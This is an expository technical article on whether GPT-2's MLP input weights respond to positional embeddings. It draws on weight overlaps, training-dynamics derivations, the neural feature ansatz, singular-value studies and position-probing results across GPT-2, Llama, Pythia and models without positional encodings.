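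Near the start of a text, the summary draws on fewer tokens. A head's attention weights add up to 1 at every position, so the average token gets much more weight at position 5 than at position 500. If a head attends equally to m unrelated tokens, the typical size of the random variation in its output is proportional to 1/√m, so it is about three times as large with 5 tokens as with 50. A neuron such as 704 may therefore reach extreme values more often near the start, even if its row is exactly perpendicular to P.

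Attention can also copy positional vectors through its values. The overlaps are modest evidence that the first layer does little of this, because its value matrix aligns with the leading directions of E but, unlike the query and key matrices, does not align as closely with the topmost directions of P. This remains uncertain because there is no reliable result for the output projection.

### The effect of the normalisation gain

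Suppose a raw W_in weights all 768 coordinates equally, so that the roughly 40 coordinates P mainly uses hold 40/768, or 5.2%, of its squared weight. If γ is 0.5 in those coordinates and 1 elsewhere, including it cuts their squared weight to a quarter and their share to 1.4%. An analysis of W_in alone would miss the clear bias against position that γ introduces.

Since GPT-2 small's first-layer gains are lower in those coordinates, the antidiagonal pattern would likely survive the correction. This reasoning doesn't apply to the other 11 layers, whose gains mostly leave these coordinates unchanged and alter only a few outliers. In many layers, the gains before the MLP raise one such outlier, coordinate 138, which contains little positional information and is related to how common a token is.

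The overlaps also cover only one layer. In later layers, the residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP and attention layer, so E and P describe less and less of it. *Positional kernels of attention heads* predicts that a fixed positional part will no longer be adequate there, because the model can form new positional signals as it runs, such as the number of the current sentence. Gibson calls these signals emergent positional embeddings. A W̃ from layer 8 could be perpendicular to every row of P and still respond strongly to an emergent positional embedding.

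### Other ways of reading MLP weights

Researchers have interpreted GPT-2's MLP weights in several other ways, most of which translate the weights into words. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) multiplied the rows of W_in by the token embedding matrix. This gives each neuron a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and the highest scores suggest what the neuron detects. The score for token t is the term w_k · E(t) in the neuron's sum.

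They justify this by rewriting the model's calculations in a space with one dimension per vocabulary item. Moving between this space and the original one requires a matrix that undoes E. The exact choice, the pseudo-inverse, worked poorly because the few top-scoring tokens did not represent the whole vector well, so they used the transpose of E. Most of the work is on GPT-2 medium. In one test of the method, they translated the parameters of a movie-review classifier into a model that had never learned the task. The resulting model reached 70% accuracy in 30% of cases.

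The method ignores biases and layer normalisation, on the grounds that normalisation changes only the size of a vector. Dividing by σ does only that, but centring and scaling by γ can also change the vector's direction, and in GPT-2 they do so in a way that affects position.

The larger problem for this question is that the scores leave out P. Even a row that responds mainly to position gets a list of top tokens. In the earlier example, where "cat" is (2, 1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1, 0), the row (0.02, 0.01, 1) scores 0.05 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog". The list would put "cat" first and make this look like a cat neuron, although moving one position changes its value fifty times as much as switching between the two animals.

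McCormick (2025) compared all of GPT-2's MLP input and output neurons with the vocabulary and warned that the comparison needs the right normalisation. The closest matches were often all very common tokens or all very rare ones, and he filtered these out. A neuron could get such a list because it responds to frequency, or because its row aligns so weakly with every token embedding that general properties of E determine the ranking. The scores alone don't distinguish these explanations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also interprets neuron weights through the vocabulary.

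Singular vectors often give clearer word lists than single neurons do. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, many of the top singular vectors of W_in correspond to a recognisable theme, such as politics or online business. The first one usually corresponds to very common or very rare tokens. Random matrices don't produce such themes. The lists become less coherent further down the ranking and make little sense by about the 100th vector. They are also less coherent in earlier layers, and most are uninterpretable in roughly the first five.

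So this method works least well in the first layer and among the trailing directions, which is where P overlaps with W_in. An unreadable list there could mean that the MLP barely uses the direction, that the direction mixes unrelated words, or that it encodes position rather than words. Projecting the singular vector onto P would identify the last case.

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) treat each singular component of the MLP weights as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the input and one that determines what the component contributes to the output. They also measure how much individual components contribute to GPT-2's predictions. This addresses a weakness of plain overlaps, since a direction with a small singular value may still matter for the output. The method doesn't divide the input patterns into token and positional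 patterns.

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) compares neuron weights with sums of token embeddings. Vector symbolic architectures represent concepts as nearly perpendicular vectors and combine them with operations such as addition. If GPT-2 works this way, a neuron that detects any of several words should have input weights close to the sum of those words' embeddings.

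A close match in individual neurons would be consistent with the diagonal overlap between W_in and E. But even a cosine of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of a row's squared length. The rest could be more tokens, noise or position, and a comparison with token embeddings alone can't show which. Choosing words to fit the row also raises the cosine. Among 50,257 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best one has a cosine of about 0.15 with any given direction, and the sum of about a dozen well-chosen ones would reach 0.5. This is only a rough guide because token embeddings are not random, but a match with three words is much better evidence than a match with fifteen.

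| Reading | What it compares | Separates position from token? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with E and P | Directions of W_in with directions of both tables | Yes, but shows order and not size |
| Kamoda and colleagues | First-layer attention weights with rows of E and P | Yes, for attention only |
| *Positional kernels of attention heads* | MLP neurons with what six heads write | Yes, for the attention part of the input |
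| Dar and colleagues | Rows of W_in with the vocabulary | No |
| *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* | Singular components with inputs and outputs | No |
| *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* | Rows of W_in with sums of token embeddings | No |

Newer methods drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits each of the 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components, eight times as many as the 768 directions of W_in. Its case studies concern attention. In one head of the sixth layer, a query component is active on names and a key component is active on the tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppresses the head's attention to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) similarly decomposes language models and uses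 the parts to trace how a model produces an output.

*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (2026) also decomposes weights, but in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that uses rotary encoding and has no positional table. In GPT-2, adding position to any of these analyses would take one more matrix product. Multiplying W̃ by the centred rows of P gives 3,072 by 1,024 numbers, which form a curve over position for each neuron in the first MLP. A nearly flat curve means that the neuron gets no useful signal from the positional embedding. For the other neurons, comparing the height of the curve with the neuron's scores for common tokens shows the size of the positional effect, which the heatmaps leave out.

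## Why training would turn MLP input weights away from position

The heatmaps show W_in at the end of training. Learning theory offers a mechanism that could have produced them. Most of its steps are short derivations, but it also relies on the conjecture that, in GPT-2, the corrections training makes to the first MLP have little to do with a token's position in the sequence.

### What one training step does to a neuron

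Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next token badly. For neuron k, let δ_k be the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's value before GELU, and let x be the normalised vector that enters the MLP. The value is w_k · x + b_k, so by the chain rule the gradient for the row w_k is δ_k x. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive the same form for any matrix that a model uses only to multiply its activations. With step size η, one step of gradient descent is

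w_k ← w_k − η · average(δ_k x)

where the average runs over the tokens in the batch. Along a positional direction u of length 1, the row changes by

change in w_k · u = −η · average(δ_k (x · u))

Suppose four tokens have positional components x · u of −1, −1, 1 and 1. If their error signals are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the products average to zero and the row doesn't move along u. If the signals are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, the average is −0.5 and w_k · u rises by 0.5η. So a weight grows along position only if the error signal correlates with position. A constant error affects the weight only briefly, because the bias adjusts until the average of δ_k is close to zero.

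Without a correlation, the row keeps whatever positional component it had at the start, and a random row has one. Two things can remove it. If the neuron's variation with position makes predictions worse, the error signal contains that variation and the gradient pushes the component down. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, also removes components that the gradient doesn't replenish. Where the two forces balance,

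w_k · u = −average(δ_k (x · u)) / λ

where λ is the strength of the decay. With no correlation, the positional weight is then exactly zero.

An overlap below chance therefore means either that training removed positional weight or that the other directions grew enough to shrink position's share. If the squared weight outside the top 30 positional directions quadrupled and the part inside stayed the same, position's share would drop from 3.9% to 1.0% without any removal. Singular values can distinguish these cases. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a 3,072 by 768 matrix has singular values between about 0.55 and 1.66, so a positional gain of 0.2 after training would have to come from removal.

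The result at balance is exact only once training has stopped changing the weights. Boix-Adsera and colleagues multiply it through by W to get their theorem,

WᵀW = −average(g xᵀ) / λ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the two sides were highly correlated at the end. For most of training they were not. GPT-2 stopped well short of this point, since Radford, Wu and colleagues reported that all four sizes still underfit their training text. For GPT-2 the formula gives a direction of travel, and W_in may not have got all the way there.

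### An example in two dimensions

Let a neuron without GELU receive

x = a · (1, 0) + b · (0.6, 0.8)

where a is the token signal, b is the position signal, and the correct output is a. The two signals are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

If the weights start along the token direction, w = (1, 0), the output is a + 0.6b. The error is 0.6b, which correlates with position, and the average of error times input is (0.36, 0.48). A step of size 0.5 moves the weights to (0.82, −0.24), which halves the response to position from 0.6 to 0.3 and lowers the response to the token from 1 to 0.82. Later steps restore the token response while removing the rest of the position response.

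The exact solution has to satisfy w · (1, 0) = 1 and w · (0.6, 0.8) = 0, which gives

w = (1, −0.75)

These weights are orthogonal to position but not parallel to the token direction, with which their overlap is 0.64. Their length is 1.25, compared with 1 for the obvious choice, because part of the row serves only to cancel b. If the position direction were (0, 1), the solution would be (1, 0), and weights orthogonal to position would also be parallel to the token direction.

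The patterns in the two heatmaps for the first MLP don't have to occur together, but they do in GPT-2 because E and P are nearly orthogonal. When a token vector and a positional vector have a cosine of c, cancelling the position makes the row longer by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). For the average cosine of 0.05, this is an increase of about 0.1%. The increase is much larger for a neuron that has to separate tokens differing mainly in the weakest directions of E, because P lies in those directions.

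With weight decay, the outcome depends on the size of the position signal. If training minimises half the squared error plus 0.05|w|², the solution is about (0.87, −0.56), with a response to position of 0.07. If b has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the solution is about (0.91, −0.04) and the response is 0.51. Training cancels most of the response when the position signal is large, but leaves most of it in place when the signal is small and adds little error.

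### Whether GPT-2's errors depend on position

The example assumes that the correct output doesn't depend on b, but GPT-2's first MLP is not given a target output. Its error signal comes back from the final prediction through 11 more layers, and there is no theorem about how that signal varies with position.

There are two reasons to expect a weak correlation. If training windows start at arbitrary points in the text, the same sentence can appear at position 40 or position 900, and the next word is the same in both cases. The MLP also doesn't have to pass position on to later attention layers, because the residual stream carries P around the MLP.

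But the correlation is unlikely to be zero, because the best prediction changes with position. At position 3 the model has almost no context, so it should spread probability over more tokens than at position 300. In some models, neurons that track position emerge with long training, which suggests that position sometimes helps.

P is also trained. Its rows receive gradients through the first MLP, so training could have moved P out of the directions that W_in amplifies instead of turning W_in away from P. Changes in the gain γ could also have contributed. The final weights look the same in each case, and only earlier training checkpoints could show which of them changed.

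### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a general rule for what weight matrices come to look like. In its later form, the neural feature ansatz is

WᵀW ∝ Aˢ, where A = average(∇f ∇fᵀ)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, A is the average gradient outer product, and s is a positive exponent. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀWᵀWu is the squared gain of the weights along u, and uᵀAu is the average squared change in the output per unit of movement along u. So the ansatz predicts that the weights amplify a direction according to how much it affects the output. If the output hardly changes along the positional directions, W_in should have little gain there. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient is (1, −0.75)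 everywhere, so the ansatz predicts that the weights align with the corrected direction rather than the token direction.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers, and found median correlations above 0.85 between the two matrices. In one of their image experiments, they placed a photograph and a handwritten digit side by side in each input, and the first layer's weights were mostly on the digit. This setup resembles the sum of E and P when that sum is close to a concatenation. They present the result as a case of simplicity bias, a tendency to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the answer. Position is also a very simple feature, so the comparison supports the idea of a position-free MLP only if position predicts little.

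The evidence does not show whether the random starting component of W_in survives along P, which is what matters for position. In the tabular tests, the first layer started near zero, and the researchers subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW. This is reasonable for studying what training adds, but it discards the random starting component. Their proofs cover gradient descent that trains one layer at a time, either in an ensemble of networks or with the layer starting at zero.

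*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the rule for linear networks of any depth L, with s = 1/L. The proof assumes that adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that their weight matrices match in a particular way, but with weight decay the effect of an unbalanced start fades exponentially. The power s affects how to interpret differences in gain in W_in. Suppose the squared sensitivity of the output is 10,000 times higher along a token direction than along a positional one. The gains then differ by a factor of 10 in a two-layer linear network, but by a factor of only 2.5 in a five-layer one. Nobody has worked out the power for GPT-2, but if something similar holds there, a modest difference in gain could go with a large difference in how much the model uses each direction.

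Both follow-up papers give cases where the ansatz fails. Tansley and colleagues consider a function that applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to each of two inputs and adds the results. The natural weights are the identity matrix, so WᵀW is also the identity. But A has off-diagonal entries, because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, and no power of A gives the identity. High agreement can also be misleading, because it may be present before training. In one of their five-layer linear networks, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after it.

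Boix-Adsera and colleagues used rare inputs to construct a case where A does not match WᵀW. Their target was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every training input was (1, 1, 0, 0), where only the first term is active. The average gradient mainly reflected this common input, while the weights mostly handled the rare inputs that needed the second term. The cosine similarity between A and WᵀW was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for their own theorem. In GPT-2, positions near the start of a text could have the same effect as these rare inputs. The first ten positions make up about 1% of a full window, so an average over all tokens would barely reflect weights that only those positions need.

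The ansatz is also partly circular. The gradient with respect to a layer's input passes back through W, so A automatically has zero sensitivity along any direction that W maps to zero. The ansatz alone therefore can't explain why W_in would be insensitive to position. That explanation also needs a link between A and the task. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) cites earlier work for the claim that the A of a trained predictor comes to resemble the A of the function it is learning, with surprisingly few samples. If that function didn't depend on position, A would have no sensitivity to position and, by the ansatz, neither would the weights. Applying this argument to GPT-2 still depends on the conjecture about its errors.

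Researchers partly understand why the correlation arises. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, trace it to how the weight changes from gradient descent interact with the layer's features before the nonlinearity, and derive the early training dynamics from simple statistics of the inputs and labels. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* extends the evidence to transformer-based language models.

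### Why input variance predicts the opposite

The input weights of GPT-2's first MLP do not simply line up with whatever varies most in their input, as principal components would. With the vector lengths assumed earlier, 3.35 for positions and 4 for tokens, the three directions of the helix have a variance of about 3.4 each. The token variance of 16, spread evenly over 768 directions, is about 0.02 each, so a leading positional direction would vary about 160 times as much as an average token direction. The strongest token directions are well above that average, and γ reduces the positional coordinates somewhat, but if the weights followed variance, P would still rank near the top, whereas in the heatmap it is near the bottom.

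Input size still matters, because each update multiplies the error by the input. In the two-dimensional example with orthogonal directions and no weight decay, each step multiplies the unwanted response by 1 − η · Var(b), so the response to a larger positional signal shrinks faster. If position were useful, a larger signal would also make the response grow faster. Because P is large, training could have quickly changed the MLP's gain along it in either direction, which makes the low gain more informative.

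### Small singular values in BERT, Pythia and Llama

If training suppresses large but unhelpful inputs, the smallest singular values of an MLP matrix should show signs of learning. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for these signs in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the singular values with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the range expected for a random matrix. For each right singular vector, they also computed the largest dot product with any principal direction of the layer's inputs on ordinary text.

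In the MLP input matrix of BERT's block 10, singular values fell outside the random range at both ends. The dot products there exceeded 0.5 (an overlap of 0.25), while random directions in 768 dimensions would reach a little over 0.1. Within the random range, the match was much weaker. Pythia's MLP matrices had the same pattern at both ends. In Llama, the smallest singular values of the two matrices that take the MLP's input also stood out. The attention output matrices were mostly close to random.

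The shape of the matrix helps explain this. A square random matrix already has some singular values near zero, but the singular values of a 3,072 by 768 random matrix all start well above zero, so training can lower the value along one direction relative to the rest. In Pythia, the directions with the largest singular values began to match the inputs within 1,000 updates, while those with the smallest did so only late in training.

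This fits the idea of active removal. The two-dimensional example would produce the same pattern for an unwanted signal, with the matrix giving unusually little gain to a direction along which the input varies a lot. This pattern is also evidence against treating the bottom of W_in's spectrum, where P lies in GPT-2, as leftover noise.

Staats and colleagues did not test position separately, so their result doesn't identify the signal as position. A principal direction of the input could also reflect token frequency or a few outlier coordinates. Pythia and Llama use rotary encoding, so they have no positional table P. BERT has one, but it is spread over more directions than GPT-2's, and block 10 is far from the input.

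The directions with the smallest singular values also turned out to be useful. When Staats and colleagues set the bottom tenth of the singular values to zero in all of Pythia's MLP input matrices, its predictions worsened more than when they removed a tenth from the middle. If those directions held only unwanted signals that the layers were suppressing, removing them completely should have done little harm. A later version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum. The low-gain positional directions in GPT-2's W_in could be useful too.

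The same measurement on GPT-2 could answer part of the question. Averaging the MLP's input over many texts at each position gives 1,024 mean vectors. Their principal directions are the ones along which the input varies most with position, whether that variation comes from P or from attention. If the singular vectors of W_in with the smallest singular values match those directions, and their gains are below the random range, then training has suppressed position in particular. The method needs no positional table, so it would also work on Pythia and Llama if position can be recovered from their hidden states.

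## How much position information reaches the MLPs

An MLP's weights determine how strongly it responds to a positional signal, but not how much of that signal it receives. After the first attention layer, the residual stream contains more than E and P, so measuring positional information there requires running the model on text and studying the resulting vectors.

### Splitting hidden states into four parts

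Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate position from text by averaging. They run a model on many texts of equal length and record the hidden state h, the residual stream at a given layer, for every text c and position t. They then write each hidden state as a sum of four vectors:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

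The global mean, μ, is the average of all the hidden states. The position mean, pos(t), is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context mean, ctx(c), is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder, resid(c, t), is the hidden state at position t in text c minus the other three terms.

Suppose one coordinate has these values in two texts of three tokens:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
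|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Text B | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

The global mean is 5, the position means are −2, 0 and 2, and the context means are 1 for text A and −1 for text B. At position 3 in text A, these parts add up to 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. The actual value is 9, so the remainder is 1.

Over the six cells, the squared differences from 5 total 34. Position contributes 16 of this, context 6 and the remainder 12, so position accounts for 47% of the variation in this coordinate.

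Before GPT-2's first layer, the hidden state is E(token) + P(t). If the texts start at arbitrary points in documents, the average token vector is about the same at every position, so pos(t) is close to row t of P minus the average row. In later layers, pos(t) also includes the positional signals that attention and the MLPs have added.

The context mean holds what all the vectors in one text share, such as a topic or a language. The current token changes from one position to the next, so its identity falls mostly into the remainder. Position could therefore be perpendicular to context and still overlap with token identity, and comparing pos with ctx would not reveal that overlap.

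### GPT-2 compared with Llama 2

On OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, GPT-2's position means have an estimated rank of about 11, averaged across layers, in a 768-dimensional space. Position therefore remains low-dimensional well beyond the embedding table. The relative norm of the position means, which compares the size of the positional part with that of the hidden states after subtracting μ, is 0.84. For Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding, it is 0.14 on the same text.

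The relative norms differ greatly between the two models, though a relative norm is not a share of variance. Position is one of the largest signals in GPT-2's residual stream, so an MLP there must give it unusually little gain to keep it from affecting the output. The signal is much smaller in Llama 2, so weights that neither amplify nor suppress position would already make Llama 2's MLPs less sensitive to it than GPT-2's.

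Position and context are also closer to perpendicular in GPT-2, with a cosine of 0.051 against 0.190 in Llama 2. Song and Zhong compare the GPT-2 value with about 0.1 for random vectors, which would put it below chance. But they describe the cosine as an average in one place and a maximum in another, and the 0.1 baseline applies to the maximum. The average for random vectors in 768 dimensions is only about 0.03 to 0.04. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the overlap is small, but not that training made it smaller than chance. Llama 2's vectors have at least 4,096 dimensions, so 0.190 is well above chance whether it is an average or a maximum. The overlap is still modest, accounting for less than 4% of a vector's squared length.

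The measurements use sequences of 512 tokens and leave out the first token. This omission matters a great deal in some models. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that the vector at position 0 is about 14 times as long as a typical later vector in both Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Its squared length is therefore about 196 times that of a typical vector. In a sequence of 512 tokens, it would account for about 28% of the total squared length, and any measure of position would largely describe that one token.

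Song and Zhong also found that the matrix combining an attention head's query and key weights contains a low-rank part aligned with the position means, so a few of its directions are reserved for comparing positions. This agrees with what Kamoda and colleagues found by multiplying out the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer. For an MLP, the equivalent test would compare W̃ with the same position means.

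The layer averages can't replace that test because they describe the stream between layers, while the MLP receives a normalised copy after attention has added its output. The averages also combine layers that may differ widely.

### Probing on both sides of W_in

A position mean shows how the average vector changes from one position to the next, while a probe tests whether position can be recovered from a single vector despite variation due to the token and context. To find out what an MLP does with position, one would train probes at three points.

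| Point | Expression | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's input | LN₂(x′) | 768 |
| Values after W_in, before GELU | W_in · LN₂(x′) + b_in | 3,072 |
| MLP's output | W_out · h + b_out | 768 |

At each point, one linear model predicts the position and another predicts the token there, perhaps from among the thousand most common. If the MLP discarded information about position but kept information about the token, we might expect the position score to fall after W_in while the token score stayed high.

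But the position score need not fall, even if W_in has very little gain along the positional directions. W_in has full rank in GPT-2 small, so multiplying its output by the pseudo-inverse returns the original input. A linear probe can absorb that multiplication into its own weights. If the probe at the input computes v · a, where a is the MLP's input, the probe after W_in can compute

v · (W_in⁺ (z − b_in)) = v · a

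where z is the vector of 3,072 values and W_in⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. The two probes make identical predictions.

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the second output depends only on position. Lowering the gain for position from 1 to 0.01 would make that output a hundred times smaller, so the probe would need a weight a hundred times larger. Nothing else would change, because the matrix adds no noise.

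Researchers usually penalise large weights to stop a probe from overfitting, which makes the probe's score depend on the gain. Suppose position is the only thing that varies along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 at the input and 0.1 after W_in. In ridge regression, a penalty that shrinks the probe's prediction by 1% at the input shrinks it by about half after W_in. The share of variance the probe explains, R², then drops from nearly 1 to about 0.75. This drop depends on the penalty as much as on the MLP, so it isn't a good measure of the MLP's effect.

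The position share of the variance is more useful. For the values after W_in, it is

position share = average over i of |z̄(i) − z̄|² / average over all tokens of |z − z̄|²

where z̄(i) is the average of z at position i and z̄ is the average over everything. In the earlier illustration, position caused 41% of the variation when W_in amplified both embeddings equally. With a gain of 1 for tokens and 0.1 for positions, the share would be 0.7%. An unpenalised probe would score the same in both places.

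GELU makes exact recovery impossible in general because it flattens negative values. But even random directions of the residual stream can be recovered from GPT-2's hidden activations, so a successful position probe after GELU would not be surprising.

A high position score at the MLP's output can mean that the MLP is adding positional information to the stream or removing some. For example, if the output contains −0.5 · P(i), a probe can recover the position perfectly even though the MLP is halving the positional signal in the stream. The dot product between the average output at each position and the stream's position mean is positive when the MLP adds positional information and negative when it removes some.

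### Controls for a position probe

The probe should be tested on texts that were not in its training data. Neighbouring tokens in a text have similar hidden states, so a probe trained on position 200 of an article can do well at position 201 by relying on features specific to that article. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained their probes on 400 documents and tested them on another 100.

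A stricter test evaluates a position probe on tokens it was not trained on. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) trained probes on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on the digits 0 to 4. If a probe succeeds, the positional signal it detects does not depend on the particular token. Conversely, a token probe can be tested on new positions by training it on positions 1 to 500 and testing it on positions 501 to 1,000. If the accuracy holds up, the code for a token is much the same at any position, which is close to what position-invariance means.

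Training the probe on shuffled position labels shows what score it reaches by chance. This control matters most when the probe has many weights and few training examples.

The values after W_in should also be compared with those from a matched random projection, such as one that keeps the singular values of W̃ but replaces its right singular vectors with random, mutually perpendicular directions. If position can be decoded equally well from both, the score results from the matrix's size and shape. A more sensitive version of this comparison keeps only the 100 strongest directions of each matrix. In GPT-2 small, a random set of 100 directions retains about 13% of the positional vectors' squared length, and the heatmaps suggest that the top 100 directions of the first MLP retain less.

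*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares three 30-layer models: one with rotary encoding, one with rotary encoding and sliding-window attention, and one with sliding-window attention but no positional encoding. Each prompt lists 20 objects and the boxes they are in. A probe on the stream entering block 15 predicts where in the list a box appears (chance is 5%). To control for content, a second probe predicts which of 82 objects is in the box (chance is about 1.2%). The objects change places between prompts, so a box's position doesn't help predict its object. Each of eight repeats uses 1,000 prompts for training and 1,000 new ones for testing.

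This design separates order in the list from content, but not from token position. The sentences all follow the same template, so later boxes also have higher token positions. Adding filler text of varying length before the list would separate list order from token position.

The controls should also include an untrained model, because Zuo and colleagues found that causal transformers with random weights and no positional encoding already have a positional pattern after one attention layer.

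### Position in models without encodings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained four versions of a model with 24 layers and 1.3 billion parameters. One had a learned positional table, like GPT-2, and one had fixed sine and cosine waves. Another used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The last had no positional encoding, yet it predicted text nearly as well as the version with the learned table, with a perplexity of 13.10 against 13.05 (lower is better). ALiBi did best, at 12.51.

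The researchers trained a small neural network, or probe, on each layer's output to predict each token's position, from 0 to 1,023, and measured how far off it was on average. For the model without a positional encoding, the probe did no better than a random baseline at the start of the network. Within four layers the model had become position-aware, and by the middle layers its probe was about as accurate as the one for the model with learned position embeddings. It also seemed to contain more information about absolute position than the ALiBi model. Shuffling the earlier tokens raised its loss from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on word order, though shuffling changes relative as well as absolute positions.

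Haviv and colleagues suspect that the causal mask is responsible. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a model can estimate the token's position by estimating how many tokens it can attend to. It could do this by spreading attention evenly over them, provided the first token is recognisable. At position i, the first token then receives a weight of 1/(i + 1). This weight falls from 0.25 to 0.2 between positions 3 and 4, but by only about 0.00001 between positions 300 and 301. The shrinking difference would explain why the probe was accurate near the start and less precise further on.

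A masked language model sees the text on both sides and has no causal mask. One trained without positional encodings had a perplexity of 147.18, compared with 4.06 for one trained with learned position embeddings.

Zuo and colleagues describe another cue, which doesn't need a special first token. If attention at position m is an even average of m unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between the outputs at positions m and n is

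cos = √(m/n), for m < n

because the two averages share m vectors. Positions 100 and 101 have a cosine of 0.995, and positions 100 and 400 have a cosine of 0.5. Nearby positions therefore end up with similar vectors, much as they do in GPT-2's positional table.

One study measured how often the nearer of two earlier positions has a vector more similar to the current position's, using 6-layer models on tasks such as addition and reversing a string of digits. For the token embeddings, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance. After the first layer, it happened 97% to 99% of the time in untrained models and 80% to 95% in trained ones. Training weakened the pattern on these tasks, so finding it in a trained model doesn't show that the model learned to encode position.

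An older explanation, from Chi and colleagues, is that the attention output vector gets shorter at later positions because it averages over more tokens. Layer normalisation removes differences in overall length, so an MLP can't detect this shrinkage directly. But the current token's own vector stays the same length, so the direction of its sum with the attention output changes with position. Normalisation preserves that direction apart from centring and the fixed gains, so the MLP can still detect the shrinkage indirectly.

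These results mean that even in a model without a positional table, the first MLP receives a weak position signal and later MLPs receive a stronger one. Some models without positional encodings also have MLP neurons that respond to position.

In all four versions, position became harder to decode in the last layers. Either a late attention or MLP layer cancels the position information, or other signals grow along the same directions and obscure it. The probes don't show which. If MLPs do the cancelling, they must be sensitive to position.

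### Position in rotary models

Lequeu and colleagues compared encodings in 6-layer models that read text in both directions. They trained the models on about 22 billion tokens and used ridge regression to predict position in 512-token documents. The table gives R² after each layer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position.

| Encoding | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
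|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned bias for relative distance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 tokens, and an R² of 0.32 to about 122. The paper's text gives 0.34 instead of 0.24 for the learned table in the last layer, but R² still falls steeply with either value.

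These models have no causal mask, so they can't compute a token's position by counting the tokens before it. The low rotary scores are therefore good evidence that rotary encoding supplies little absolute position by itself. Scores above zero may come from attention to the special token at the start of each document, since the distance from that token is the absolute position. Most chatbots use causal models, so the low scores don't apply to them.

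Lequeu and colleagues also built a model with separate parts for position (48 dimensions) and content (720 dimensions). Attention copied information within each part but not between them, and only the MLP could write combinations of the two into the stream. The positional part came to encode document structure, with tokens from the same sentence clustering together. This structure disappeared when they gave each part its own MLP.

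In this model, the MLP usefully combines position with content. The model is small, and its unusual design leaves the MLP as the only place for such combinations, but it is still evidence against a general rule that MLPs ignore position. Newlines at positions 40 and 400 mark different boundaries, so a model that tracks paragraphs may need an MLP that responds to both the token and its position.

"Position" can also mean how far a token is through its sentence. In the same model, this could be predicted from the content part with an R² of about 0.75 in the middle layers, and hardly at all from the positional part. An MLP could therefore vary strongly with position in the sentence even if its weights were perpendicular to every direction that encodes the token's position in the document.

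For causal rotary models, Ruscio and colleagues measured attention instead of probing hidden states. For each head in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, they fitted the attention scores with a separate value for every distance between tokens. They then added the two absolute positions to the fit and recorded how much R² rose. R² wouldn't rise if rotary attention depended only on distance.

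The average rise was small, between 0.014 and 0.018 in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B. Most of it came from the start of the sequence. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rise was 0.296 for the first five positions and 0.003 for positions 200 to 255. In Llama 3.2 1B, random tokens gave almost the same average as natural text, so this dependence on position doesn't come from the meaning of the words.

The causal mask again provides one explanation. Even if the score depends only on distance, the attention weight is

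a(i, j) = exp(f(i − j)) / Z(i), with Z(i) = exp(f(0)) + … + exp(f(i))

and Z(i) has more terms at later positions. It changes quickly at first and then settles if attention fades with distance. The other source is position already present in the residual stream, which enters the queries and keys.

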